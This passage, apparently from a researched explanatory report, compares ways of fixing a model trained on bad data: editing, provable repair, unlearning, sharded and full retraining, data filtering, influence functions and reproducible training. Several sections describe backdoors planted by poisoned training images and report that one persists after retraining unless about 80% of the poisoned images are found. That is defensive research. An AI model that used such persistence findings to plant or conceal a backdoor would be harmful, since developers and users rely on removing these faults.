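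The number of broken answers is a fair measure of what users would experience after a replacement, but it does not isolate the effect of the added data. Some of those answers would probably have changed in a plain rerun on the original data too, and the comparison does not include one.

Editing compares better with retraining when the target is narrow. Tokui and colleagues also tried to repair only the confusion of cats with dogs in VGG-16, which misclassified about 339 cats. NeuRecover fixed about 16 of these errors and broke about 40 correct answers across all classes. Retraining fixed about 59 and broke about 400, although it also fixed enough other errors to raise overall accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. An owner who must investigate every new failure by hand may well prefer NeuRecover's result, but neither method fixed enough errors for an owner who needs most of the cats classified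 correctly.

Arachne looks much worse in the later paper, partly because the setups differ and perhaps partly because Tokui and colleagues had to rebuild it from its published description. Even in the original tests, accuracy on held-out images fell from 72.3% to 70.0% as Arachne repaired 15 of 20 errors, one after another, in a fully trained network. Sohn and colleagues present such patches as a stopgap and write, "We must properly retrain our models instead of patching".

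### Repairs with a guarantee

Unlike fine-tuning and Arachne, provable repair guarantees that the listed errors will disappear. Goldberger and colleagues define the minimal modification problem as finding the network closest to the original that has the same design and gives the required answers on a list of inputs. They measure closeness by either the sum of the changes to the parameters or the largest single change.

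The general problem is very hard, so the method changes one layer at a time. In the toy classifier, the two neurons pass on 0 and 2 for the input (3, 4). If only the output parameters change, those two values stay fixed and the scores vary in direct proportion to the changes. A linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints, can then find exactly how small the largest parameter change can be. Changing the first layer is harder because a neuron may switch on or off as its parameters change, and the scores then no longer vary in proportion.

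Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this problem by using two copies of the network. A frozen copy determines which neurons are on, and an editable copy computes the values. The scores then vary linearly with changes to any single layer of the editable copy, so a linear program can repair that layer. The method can also cover infinitely many inputs, such as every image on the line between a clear digit and the same digit in fog. However, the repaired model no longer has the original network's design.

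Changing a model's parameters as little as possible can still substantially alter its other behaviour, although the argument for minimal changes is that they are less likely to do so. Some of the best evidence comes from Goldberger and colleagues. They took a handwritten-digit classifier with 97% accuracy, which its makers had trained to give unexpected labels to 100 secret images called watermarks. For each watermark in turn, they computed the smallest change to the output layer that would alter its label. When they minimised the largest single change, accuracy fell to 87% on average. When they minimised the sum of the changes, it averaged 94% but fell as low as 56%. Altering five watermarks at once reduced average accuracy to 59% with the first method and 86% with the second. Watermarks are meant to be hard to remove, so it may be possible to fix ordinary errors with less loss of accuracy.

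Their second test involved an aircraft collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xu, one version of which uses 45 small networks to advise pilots when to turn. One network violated a rule that it should advise a weak turn or none under certain conditions. The rule covers infinitely many situations, so fixing the one known violation was not enough. Goldberger and colleagues ran a loop:

1. Find the smallest change that corrects every violation found so far.
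2. Use a verification program to search for another violation.
3. If there is one, add it to the list and start again from the original network.

The first two repairs changed one parameter each, and the third changed two. The verifier was still checking the third repair after several days, so the researchers stopped it without knowing whether the repair had worked.

Provable repair has since become much faster. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) repaired all 36 ACAS Xu networks they tried, which had violated one of the system's safety rules. Each repair took about 21 seconds or less, and the best earlier method repaired only eight of the networks. However, each network has only 300 hidden neurons. The system's training and test data are also not public, so the experiment shows that the rule now holds but not how much the networks' other advice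 changed.

Ma and colleagues also tested larger networks on a fault that comes directly from bad data. A backdoor is a fault that an attacker creates by slipping doctored examples into the training set, so that a small pattern in an image triggers a wrong answer. The researchers gave each method 50 triggered images to correct, then measured accuracy on normal images and on other triggered images. The fine-tuning and unlearning methods also received clean images amounting to 1% of the training data. These are the results for one attack on CIFAR-10:

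| Method | ResNet-18, normal images | ResNet-18, other triggered images | VGG-11, normal images | VGG-11, other triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 93.6% | 12.1% | 91.5% | 12.4% |
| ProRepair (Ma and colleagues) | 90.5% | 89.8% | 89.7% | 87.2% |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur's method | 92.4% | 36.6% | 36.6% | 36.0% |
| I-REPAIR (targeted fine-tuning) | 84.8% | 57.0% | 87.1% | 13.4% |
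| SEAM (unlearning) | 44.0% | 41.3% | 66.5% | 55.3% |

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method corrected all 50 listed images in VGG-11, as it guarantees, but the guarantee covers only those images, and the repaired network was wrong on nearly two thirds of normal images. ProRepair did far better, but across all its tests on the two designs it corrected only about 70% of the other triggered images on average, so a substantial part of the fault remained. The comparison leaves out retraining from scratch, which would have been informative because Ma and colleagues note that some repairs by the older method took longer than training a new model.

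### Approximate unlearning

Repair methods are meant to correct wrong answers, whereas approximate unlearning adjusts the old model's parameters so that it resembles a model trained without the data in question. The rule described earlier for removing examples from a regression is a form of approximate unlearning.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that the available proofs establish that the adjusted model is similar to a retrained one by some mathematical definition, under specific assumptions and often only with a certain probability. Nearly all the methods with such proofs were developed for models that choose from a fixed set of answers, and they do not carry over directly to models that generate text or images. Without a proof, an owner can rely only on tests. SEAM's results above show that an unlearning method can badly damage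 a network when clean data are scarce, though the figures come from the developers of a competing method.

Some methods called unlearning leave the data's influence in the model. *PRUNE* keeps the old parameters unchanged and adds a small patch network, which activates only for inputs very similar to the withdrawn example and pushes the answer to a different label. This may satisfy someone who wants visible proof that the model no longer recognises their data. It would be a poor way to repair the postal service's classifier, because the patch picks the new label at random, and a crossed seven previously misread as a four might then be misread as a two.

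*PRUNE* also makes the fair criticism that a retrained model often gives the same answer on a withdrawn example as the old model did, because similar examples remain in the data. An outside auditor who can only query the model therefore cannot tell whether the owner retrained it, and would need the training records to be certain.

### Retraining only the affected part

An owner can reduce the computation needed for retraining by splitting the training data in advance. Suppose the postal service splits its 60,000 images into ten shards of 6,000, trains a separate classifier on each, and combines their predictions by vote. If it later finds one bad label, it retrains only the classifier whose shard contained that label, which takes about a tenth of the computation needed to retrain all ten. Bogen and colleagues call this type of approach structural removal and note that it gives the same guarantee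 as retraining the whole model.

Sharding also limits how much the model's behaviour can change. Nine of the ten classifiers stay the same, and one changed vote can reduce the winning label's lead over any other by at most two, so every digit whose label led by three or more votes keeps that label. But each classifier learns from a tenth of the data, which usually makes it less accurate.

The saving depends on where the bad labels are. Ten bad labels scattered at random would affect six or seven of the ten shards on average, and 300 would almost certainly affect all of them. If the postal service had instead assigned images to shards by annotator, all 300 could have been in one shard. So grouping data by source is better when errors are likely to come from one source, although it makes the shards less alike. Neither way of sharding helps with a single model already trained on all the data.

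### The case for retraining

Retraining the whole model, or every part that was trained on the bad data, is the only option that removes the data's influence by construction. The owner doesn't need to know which parameters were at fault or foresee every way the fault might show. This matters a great deal with a backdoor, because the owner may have seen only a few of the inputs that trigger it.

The law sometimes leaves a developer little choice but to delete the old model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built with its users' photographs. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had illegally collected from children. Such an order covers the model itself, and a patched or fine-tuned copy is still derived from that model. European law is less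 settled. Bogen and colleagues report that machine-learning researchers often take the right to erasure in the EU's data protection law to cover trained models, but that this reading is disputed. They add that deleting an entire model at one person's request would probably go too far.

Retraining also did well on accuracy in the experiments above. Training from a random start generally matched or beat a plain warm start, and retraining on added data beat both editing tools in the tests by Tokui and colleagues. Each retraining also starts afresh, so patches do not accumulate over repeated corrections.

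Bogen and colleagues say retraining is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. Sotoudeh and Thakur add that the original data may no longer exist, or that the owner may have had to delete them. Retraining on corrected data also removes only the examples that someone has identified as bad, and even removing every bad example does not guarantee different behaviour. Bogen and colleagues describe a model that could still produce something resembling Spiderman after its owner had removed every copyrighted image of him, because such models generalise from the remaining data. Similarly, a retrained digit classifier may still read some crossed sevens as fours because they look like fours.

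The strongest argument against retraining is that it can change unrelated behaviour, but the owner can limit those changes. Retraining can start from a checkpoint saved before the bad data entered training, which is as free of that data's influence as a random start and closer to the old model. The owner can also train the new model to imitate the old one where the old one was right. Removing the bad data's influence from a finished model is much harder. An owner who has the data and computing power to retrain should therefore usually do so, and patch the old model in the meantime if the fault is urgent. Permanently editing the old model makes more sense when the fault is narrow, the rest of the model has passed expensive checks, and nobody requires the data's influence to be removed.

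| Option | Cost | Certainty that the bad data's influence is gone | Preservation of other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Highest; needs the full dataset | Complete for the data identified as bad | Not guaranteed; hundreds of answers in 10,000 changed for the worse in some tests |
| Retraining affected shards | A fraction of the full cost if the bad data are concentrated; needs planning | Same as retraining from scratch | Good when few shards change |
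| Warm start on all corrected data | Up to 2.7 times less than retraining, with adjustments | None guaranteed | Probably better than retraining, but little measured |
| Fine-tuning on faulty cases | Low | None guaranteed | Often poor, with damage to unrelated classes |
| Search-based editing | Low to moderate | None; targets answers, not influence | Good for narrow repairs with NeuRecover; uneven with Arachne |
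| Provable repair | From seconds to hours | None; guarantees only the specified answers | From very good to ruinous, depending on method and network |
| Approximate unlearning | Usually well below retraining | Partial, and only under the assumptions of a proof | Varies; severe losses when clean data are scarce |

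## Correcting the data and predicting what the correction will change

Correcting the data can also make the new model lose behaviour the owner wanted to keep, even if the owner repeats the rest of the old training run exactly. The corrected examples seldom differ from the old ones only in the flaw. A correction can miss some of the bad data and remove some good data.

### Finding enough of the bad data

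So far the postal service has known about all 300 of its bad labels, but few owners know about all of theirs. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested what happens when an owner identifies and deletes only some of the bad examples.

The researchers damaged image collections in two ways. For a backdoor, they turned pixels in the bottom-right corner of an image white, covering 0.3% of the image, and changed its label to class zero. For a confusion test, they picked two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and gave half the images in each class the other class's label. They then revealed a random 10% of the damaged images to each repair method, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and measured accuracy on the affected kinds of image over three random seeds.

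Retraining without the damaged images worked best when the researchers revealed all of them. With swapped labels, it improved steadily as they revealed more. With the backdoor, it brought no improvement until they had revealed about 80% of the damaged images. The damaged images made up only 1% of the training data, or 500 images in CIFAR-10. An owner who found and deleted 350 of them and then fully retrained the model would still have the backdoor.

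The difference probably comes from the data that remain. No clean image contains the white patch, so no correctly labelled examples offset the backdoor images that the owner missed. But after the owner deletes 80% of the mislabelled cats in CIFAR-10, 2,500 correctly labelled cats remain to offset the 500 still mislabelled.

The postal service could be in either position. If other annotators labelled plenty of crossed sevens correctly, missing a few bad labels should do little harm. If nearly all crossed sevens went to the one careless annotator, the fault would behave more like a backdoor, and relabelling should work better than deleting. Suppose the service finds 240 of the 300 bad labels. If it deletes those images, the remaining 60 crossed sevens are all labelled four. If it relabels them, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by four to one. Goel and colleagues tested only deletion, arguing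 that owners often cannot obtain the right labels.

When the owner has found few of the bad examples, retraining may not be the best repair. Selective Synaptic Dampening, an unlearning method, shrinks the parameters that matter far more to the identified bad examples than to the rest of the data. It removed the backdoor after the researchers revealed only 10% of the damaged images, but it lowered accuracy on unaffected images by about 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100. It did nothing to repair the damage from the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues found that a few parameters stood out strongly in the backdoored network but not in the one trained on swapped labels, which probably explains why the method worked only on the backdoor. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also says that retraining stops being the gold standard once unidentified bad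 data may remain.

An owner can at least estimate how much bad data it has missed by rechecking a random sample. If the postal service rechecks 3,000 of its 60,000 labels and finds 15 bad ones, the full set probably contains about 300, and plausibly between 170 and 500. It has found only about 5% of them, so it should look for a pattern, such as a shared annotator, that leads to the rest. But Goel and colleagues point to results in learning theory suggesting that finding the rest may be impossible when the known sample is small and the damage is hard to spot.

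### What a filter takes with it

Owners who worry about missing bad examples tend to use broad filters, which also remove good ones. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, published by OpenAI in 2022, describes the side effects in unusual detail. OpenAI wanted to keep violent and sexual pictures out of the training data for DALL·E 2, a model that generated images from written descriptions. It built classifiers to find these pictures and accepted many false alarms to miss very few, because teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of a collection of several hundred million images, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

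To check the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, another image generator, with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended. But for the harmless prompt "a ceo", it generated almost exclusively men, whereas the unfiltered model had generated more men than women.

OpenAI suspected that the filters had removed more pictures of women than of men, either because the collection showed women in sexualised contexts more often or because the classifiers were biased. The captions supported this suspicion, since filtering made the word "woman" 14% rarer in them and the word "man" 6% rarer.

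Relative to "man", "woman" became only about 9% rarer, which seems a small change to have such a visible effect. But an average over all captions can hide a much larger change among, say, pictures of people in offices. Some of the effect may also be variation between training runs, since OpenAI describes only one model of each kind.

Its remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Cats then make up two thirds of the remaining images. Counting the loss on each dog image twice restores the balance.

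To do this without listing categories by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to predict whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 for "unfiltered", images of that kind are four times as common in the unfiltered collection, so the image gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI kept this classifier weak so that it would pick up the broad categories that the filter had thinned out, because a powerful one might have learned to reproduce the filter itself. The weights brought both "woman" and "man" to within about 1% of their original frequency. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, its output on the problem prompts became much more like the unfiltered model's.

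Weighting can only increase the influence of examples that remain in the dataset. If the postal service discarded everything the careless annotator had labelled, and that annotator had handled all the mail from one region, there would be no examples of that region's handwriting left to weight.

The share of data removed is a poor guide to the harm. A filter that removed a twentieth of the data changed how OpenAI's model depicted a chief executive. OpenAI also deleted near-duplicate images, almost a quarter of the collection, to stop the model from copying its training pictures. This deletion did no measured harm. The copying disappeared in a test with 50,000 prompts, and human judges slightly preferred the new model's images.

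### Filtering the text behind a language model

Filtering can leave general ability intact even when it removes a lot of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), aiming to produce models that lacked certain knowledge related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final phase, which reduced the share removed there to 5.0%. The filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

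The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the filtered subject when they could not compare a list of possible answers. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on roughly 300 million tokens of text about that subject. The researchers saw no decline on tests of common sense, reading, and general knowledge outside biology.

For someone replacing a model, this is reassuring only about average scores. The models had no post-training to make them follow instructions, so the experiment could not show whether filtering weakens refusals. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may change behaviour in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

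One such change appeared when Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, studied toxic text. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, to which they added between 0% and 25% of posts from 4chan, a forum with little moderation. They trained each mixture with two seeds. Then they tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic:

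- a prompt asking for respectful output
- supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers
- steering, which shifts the model's internal values away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text

The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of test prompts about demographic groups. Lower is better.

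| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with toxic text was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it lost less of its general ability to predict text. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained on enough toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly from other concepts, so a later treatment can suppress it without disturbing much else. The benefit of steering shrank when more than 10% of the training text was toxic.

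The models are small, and the difference for supervised fine-tuning is under two points, which may be chance. The models with toxic text also trained on more text in total, because Li and colleagues added the toxic text to the clean text instead of replacing some of it. Still, the results for DPO and steering are large enough to worry a developer who cleans the pretraining data and then repeats the old post-training unchanged. The same post-training may work less well on the new model, and the model may be harder to control in the area the developer was trying to improve.

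O'Brien and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two results. Precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so a filter can keep it out. A tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge, so a model can acquire it despite the filter, and may need to have seen bad examples to avoid it reliably. They support this with tests on another team's models, in which filtering out harmful text did not consistently protect against fine-tuning attacks. The distinction is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis, and neither team trained matching models with both kinds of filter.

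### Influence functions

Given such surprises, an owner would like to predict the effect of a correction before paying for a retraining. The standard tool is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to estimate how a fitted model would change if one example were missing. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, give it in this form, where θ* stands for the trained parameters, N for the number of training examples and z for the example to remove:

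new parameters ≈ θ* + (1/N) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The term ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, a list with one slope for each parameter. It points in the direction that increases this loss fastest. Training on z pushed the parameters the opposite way, so removing z lets them move in this direction.

H is the Hessian, a square matrix that describes how the average loss over the training data curves in every direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, is like dividing by the curvature, so the parameters move far in directions where the loss is nearly flat and only a little where it curves steeply. The factor 1/N is the weight of one example in the average.

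If the weight of z is reduced by a small amount ε, the slope of the altered loss is zero at its new lowest point, so the slope of the original average loss there must equal ε∇L(z). Close to θ*, that slope is approximately H times the change in the parameters, so the change is approximately εH⁻¹∇L(z). Setting ε to 1/N removes the example entirely.

The predicted change in a test case's loss is the sum, over all parameters, of each parameter's shift times the slope of the loss in that parameter. Correcting a label amounts to removing an example and adding it back with the right label, so the gradient in the formula becomes the gradient with the wrong label minus the gradient with the right one.

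When the loss is convex with a single minimum, the formula estimates where that minimum will move. The estimate is good when the removed example is a small part of the data. In the earlier regression, it would predict a shift of −0.23 instead of the true −0.64, because the bad example was one of only three and supplied most of the curvature. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* by Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026) gives a version for groups of examples that avoids this error by using the curvature of the remaining data, as the earlier removal rule did.

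### Why the formula fails for neural networks

A network's Hessian H is enormous (about 529 billion entries for SqueezeNet), so researchers approximate the product H⁻¹∇L(z) without writing out H. The loss may also be flat or curve downwards in some directions, which breaks the formula. Researchers usually fix this by adding a constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. The derivation assumes that the model starts at a minimum of the loss, but training normally stops before reaching one.

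Bae and colleagues measured how much each departure matters. They began with a real retraining without the chosen example and changed one thing at a time until they arrived at the formula's prediction. Each change gave them one part of the error:

1. The warm-start gap is the difference between training again from the original starting parameters and continuing from the trained ones.
2. The proximity gap comes from damping, which acts as a penalty for moving away from the old parameters.
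3. The non-convergence gap arises because retraining also continues an unfinished run. The model changes simply because it trains for longer.
4. The linearisation error comes from replacing a curved relationship with a straight line.
5. The solver error comes from approximating H⁻¹∇L(z).

They removed one randomly chosen example at a time, 20 times per model. The table shows the average distance between the models' outputs on the training data. These distances can be compared only within a row.

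| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Small plain network, clothing images | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| AlexNet, handwritten digits | 13.40 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-layer transformer, English text | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

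For logistic regression, which has a convex loss, every part disappears. For the networks, the mathematical approximations contribute little, and the warm-start gap is the largest part or close to it. Bae and colleagues made the fresh start as similar to the old run as they could, using the same starting parameters and batch order, so an owner who retrains with a new seed should expect a larger gap.

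With errors this large, the formula could not usefully predict the effects of retraining. Bae and colleagues compared its predicted changes in test loss on handwritten digits with the actual changes after retraining from scratch. Across five networks, the correlation ranged from −0.55 to 0.45.

The predictions did match models that Bae and colleagues trained to keep the old model's outputs on the training data and stay near its parameters, while raising the loss on the removed example. The correlation was between 0.81 and 0.99. An influence function therefore predicts fairly well what a careful edit of the old model would do, but anyone retraining from scratch needs a different prediction.

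Influence functions are still useful for finding bad labels. In another test, Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of a set of handwritten digits and ranked the examples by how much removing each one from the training data would raise the loss on that same example. Inspecting the top fifth of the list would uncover over 80% of the mislabelled digits, compared with about 20% for a random fifth. Consistent errors are probably harder to find this way, because if several hundred crossed sevens are labelled as fours, a model trained without one of them can still learn the wrong label from the rest.

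Relying on the formula for more than that can fail, as Wu and colleagues found in a September 2026 study. They note that their group version holds only if the retrained model ends up in the same basin as the old one. They used it to calculate small changes to the training images that should make further training imitate removing a group of examples, then compared the result with actually retraining from the same seed. In all three seeds, their method left the model further from the retrained one than two existing unlearning methods did. They tested only randomly chosen examples and one way of using the formula, so other uses may do better.

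### Predicting one run or the average of many

Data attribution methods link a model's behaviour to its training data. Some of the confusion about them comes from not specifying what they should predict. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) draws the lesson from recent work that researchers should settle this before they judge any approximation. A model's owner might want to know how retrained models will behave on average, how much they will vary, or how one particular run would have turned out.

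Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show why the choice matters. If the seed is free to vary, the expected squared error of any prediction has two parts:

expected squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome across runs

A better method can reduce the error in predicting the average change, but not the variation between reruns. Suppose the probability that the postal classifier assigns to "seven" for a certain image typically varies by 0.1 between reruns, and the correction raises the average by 0.02. Even a perfect prediction of the average will usually differ from the result of a single retraining by far more than 0.02.

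Most existing methods estimate the average effect, but their results can depend on the training run they start from. *f-INE* (2025) reports that three common methods, including influence functions, give inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changes. It proposes a score that compares two whole distributions, one with a given example in the training data and one without it, so that an example counts as influential only if its effect can be distinguished from the randomness of training.

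Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, go further by trying to predict how the full spread of retrained models will change. In one small regression problem, removing a certain example moved the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. A method that measured only changes in the average would have ranked that example as unimportant. They found handwritten digits with the same property and confirmed the prediction by retraining. A correction that looks harmless on average could therefore still make some answers depend much more on the seed.

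Mlodozeniec and colleagues estimate the new spread by training several models and calculating how the example's weight affected every step of each model's training. They also prove that, under certain assumptions that don't include a convex loss, influence functions approximate this calculation when training is long. This may explain why influence functions are sometimes useful for networks despite the results of Bae and colleagues. However, the demonstrations are small and provide little evidence about large models.

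MAGIC predicts the outcome of a single training run with fixed starting parameters and a fixed data order, which removes the second part of the error. It works backwards through the run, adding up the effect of each example's weight on the outcome at every step. This gives the exact rate at which the outcome changes with each example's weight, which older methods approximate.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by deleting random sets of examples and retraining with everything else fixed. When they deleted 1% of CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the predicted and real loss of a small image classifier was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. When they deleted 1% of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as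 more data was deleted, up to 20%. The effect of bad labels that all push the model in the same direction may also be harder to predict than that of random deletions, because it is larger.

These results are compatible with the experiments by Kwok and colleagues, in which changing one parameter at the start could send a network to a different basin, because MAGIC requires a smooth training procedure. In a smooth procedure, a small change in an example's weight has a roughly proportional effect. Many standard procedures are not smooth. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, which skips the period when Kwok and colleagues found networks to be most sensitive. The prediction then leaves out any effect the bad data had during those first steps.

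For each test case, MAGIC also takes three to five times as much computation as a training run. The result covers the removal of any small set of examples, so the computation could be worthwhile for an owner who is choosing among many possible corrections and cares about a few crucial cases. If the postal service already knows which labels it will change, retraining once with the old seed takes less computation and shows the correction's actual effect on every test case.

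## Repeating the old training run as closely as possible

A seed fixes a run's random choices, so the old seed is worth reusing when retraining on the corrected data, to keep the new model close to the old one. This helps less than one might expect, because the seed does not control everything that affects a run, and the corrected data would change the run even if the owner repeated everything else exactly.

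### What the seed leaves open

The seed normally determines the starting parameters, the order of the data, the random alterations of the images, and dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) trained image classifiers repeatedly on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most training, with the same starting parameters and batches each time. The spread in test accuracy was still about 74% of the spread with different seeds.

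In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), fixing the seeds for the starting parameters, data order and image alterations produced the same network every time. Whether fixing the seeds is enough depends on the software and hardware.

Random choices can differ even with the same seed. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU generate three different sequences of random numbers from one seed. Standard data-loading software also tends to form different batches when the number of processors changes.

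| What the run depends on | Does the old seed reproduce it? |
|---|---|
| Starting parameters, dropout, image alterations | Yes, if the random-number generator is the same |
| Order of the data | Yes, if the loading software and usually the number of processors are the same |
| Software versions | No |
| Type and number of processors | No |
| Order in which the processors add rounded numbers | No |

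The order of addition matters because computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add a = 100, b = 0.4 and c = 0.4:

- (a + b) + c: 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding 0.4 again gives 100.
- a + (b + c): 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Real computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens in the last ones. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small calculations that run side by side. If each adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, the order of the additions can change from run to run. A new software version may also group the additions differently. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) traces differing results to splitting a language model over a different number of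 GPUs.

### One bit is enough

These rounding differences are tiny. In one test in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021), the rounding changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. To find out how much these differences matter by the end of training, Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 hundreds of times, varying one source of randomness at a time, with 100 runs for each. They then counted how often two of the resulting networks gave different answers.

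They then removed all these sources and changed one starting parameter by the smallest amount the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

| What differed between runs | Test images on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|
| Starting parameters | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 10.6% |
| Image alterations | 10.7% |
| Rounding in the GPU's software library | 10.5% |
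| All of these | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting parameter | 10.6% |

The single-bit change had almost the same effect as choosing new starting parameters. Any source of randomness that affects the parameters at all will therefore cause about this much disagreement, and removing only some sources will barely reduce it. The exception was linear models, whose loss is convex and whose test predictions did not change.

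Disagreement varies a lot with the task. For a small classifier of handwritten digits with 99.14% accuracy, all sources together caused disagreement on 0.56% of images, and the single-bit change alone caused disagreement on 0.30%. If the postal service's classifier behaves similarly, a rerun that differs by one bit would change about 30 answers in 10,000. This is the most encouraging result for the postal service because here an almost exact repeat roughly halved the disagreement.

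*Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) separates the randomness of the training recipe from that of the hardware and software. With every seed fixed, the hardware and software still caused substantial disagreement between runs, although less than the recipe did. Average accuracy varied little, but accuracy within small groups varied much more. For example, one classifier was trained to detect a trait that appeared in 22,880 pictures of women and only 1,387 of men, and its results for men varied disproportionately between runs. An owner worried about lost behaviour should therefore first check cases that are rare in the training data.

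Averaging the outputs of several networks reduces the variation. In experiments by Summers and Dinneen, two ten-network averages disagreed on 2.9% of images, but each average took ten times as much training as a single network. They reduced disagreement to 4.6% without extra training by averaging the predictions of five snapshots from a single run over several flipped and cropped copies of each image. However, if the old model is a single network, its owner can reduce the variation only in the new model.

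### What exact repetition costs

Developers can make training repeatable down to the last bit, and *DASH* (2026) describes this as increasingly standard industry practice for large language models. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model repeatable in this sense. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repeatability for large models a "tractable engineering problem" rather than a fundamental limit.

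Most of the available tools work only while the hardware and software stay the same. Yang and colleagues note that PyTorch, a widely used training library, limits its guarantee of reproducibility to one release on one platform. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that reproducibility settings do not carry over from one GPU design to another, and that networks trained on different designs can be about equally accurate yet give very different predictions. The chipmaker AMD's guide, *Determinism and reproducibility*, distinguishes runs that only fix the seed, which add little overhead, from runs that are identical in every bit, which need special settings and may be slower.

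Donaghy and colleagues removed the dependence on hardware when they trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every supported processor. It computes each random number directly from the seed and a position, so the number of processors makes no difference. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, and anyone can recompute any step on a single machine and compare the result bit by bit.

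Reported slowdowns from making training reproducible vary widely. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) gives a small example, a network in which only one operation depended on the order of addition. That operation made 1,000 trained copies impossible to reproduce, and removing its dependence on order more than doubled the training time.

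| What was made repeatable | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| A GPU software library (Summers and Dinneen) | About 15% slower |
| Image classifiers on several GPU types (Zhuang and colleagues) | Up to 746% more time |
| One operation in a small network (*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity*) | 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18 |
| Matrix multiplication (Yang and colleagues) | About 20% slower |
| Attention, the step in which a transformer combines information across a text (*DASH*) | Up to 37.9% slower |
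| A whole run, identical on different hardware (Donaghy and colleagues) | About five times slower |

Large developers can now make training repeatable with less slowdown than before. Yang and colleagues report that DeepSeek's repeatable matrix multiplication matches or beats the standard method in most major uses, and *DASH* speeds up part of the attention step by up to 1.28 times. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) also keeps results identical when a model is split across processors in different ways during reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers.

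None of this helps if the old run was not repeatable. Turning on the special settings now makes future runs repeatable, but it cannot recover the order in which the old processors added their numbers.

### Why corrected data still change the run

If the old run was fully repeatable and the owner still has the same software and hardware, training again on the old data would reproduce the old model, including its flaw. But the owner wants to train on corrected data, and a small change to the dataset can alter nearly every batch.

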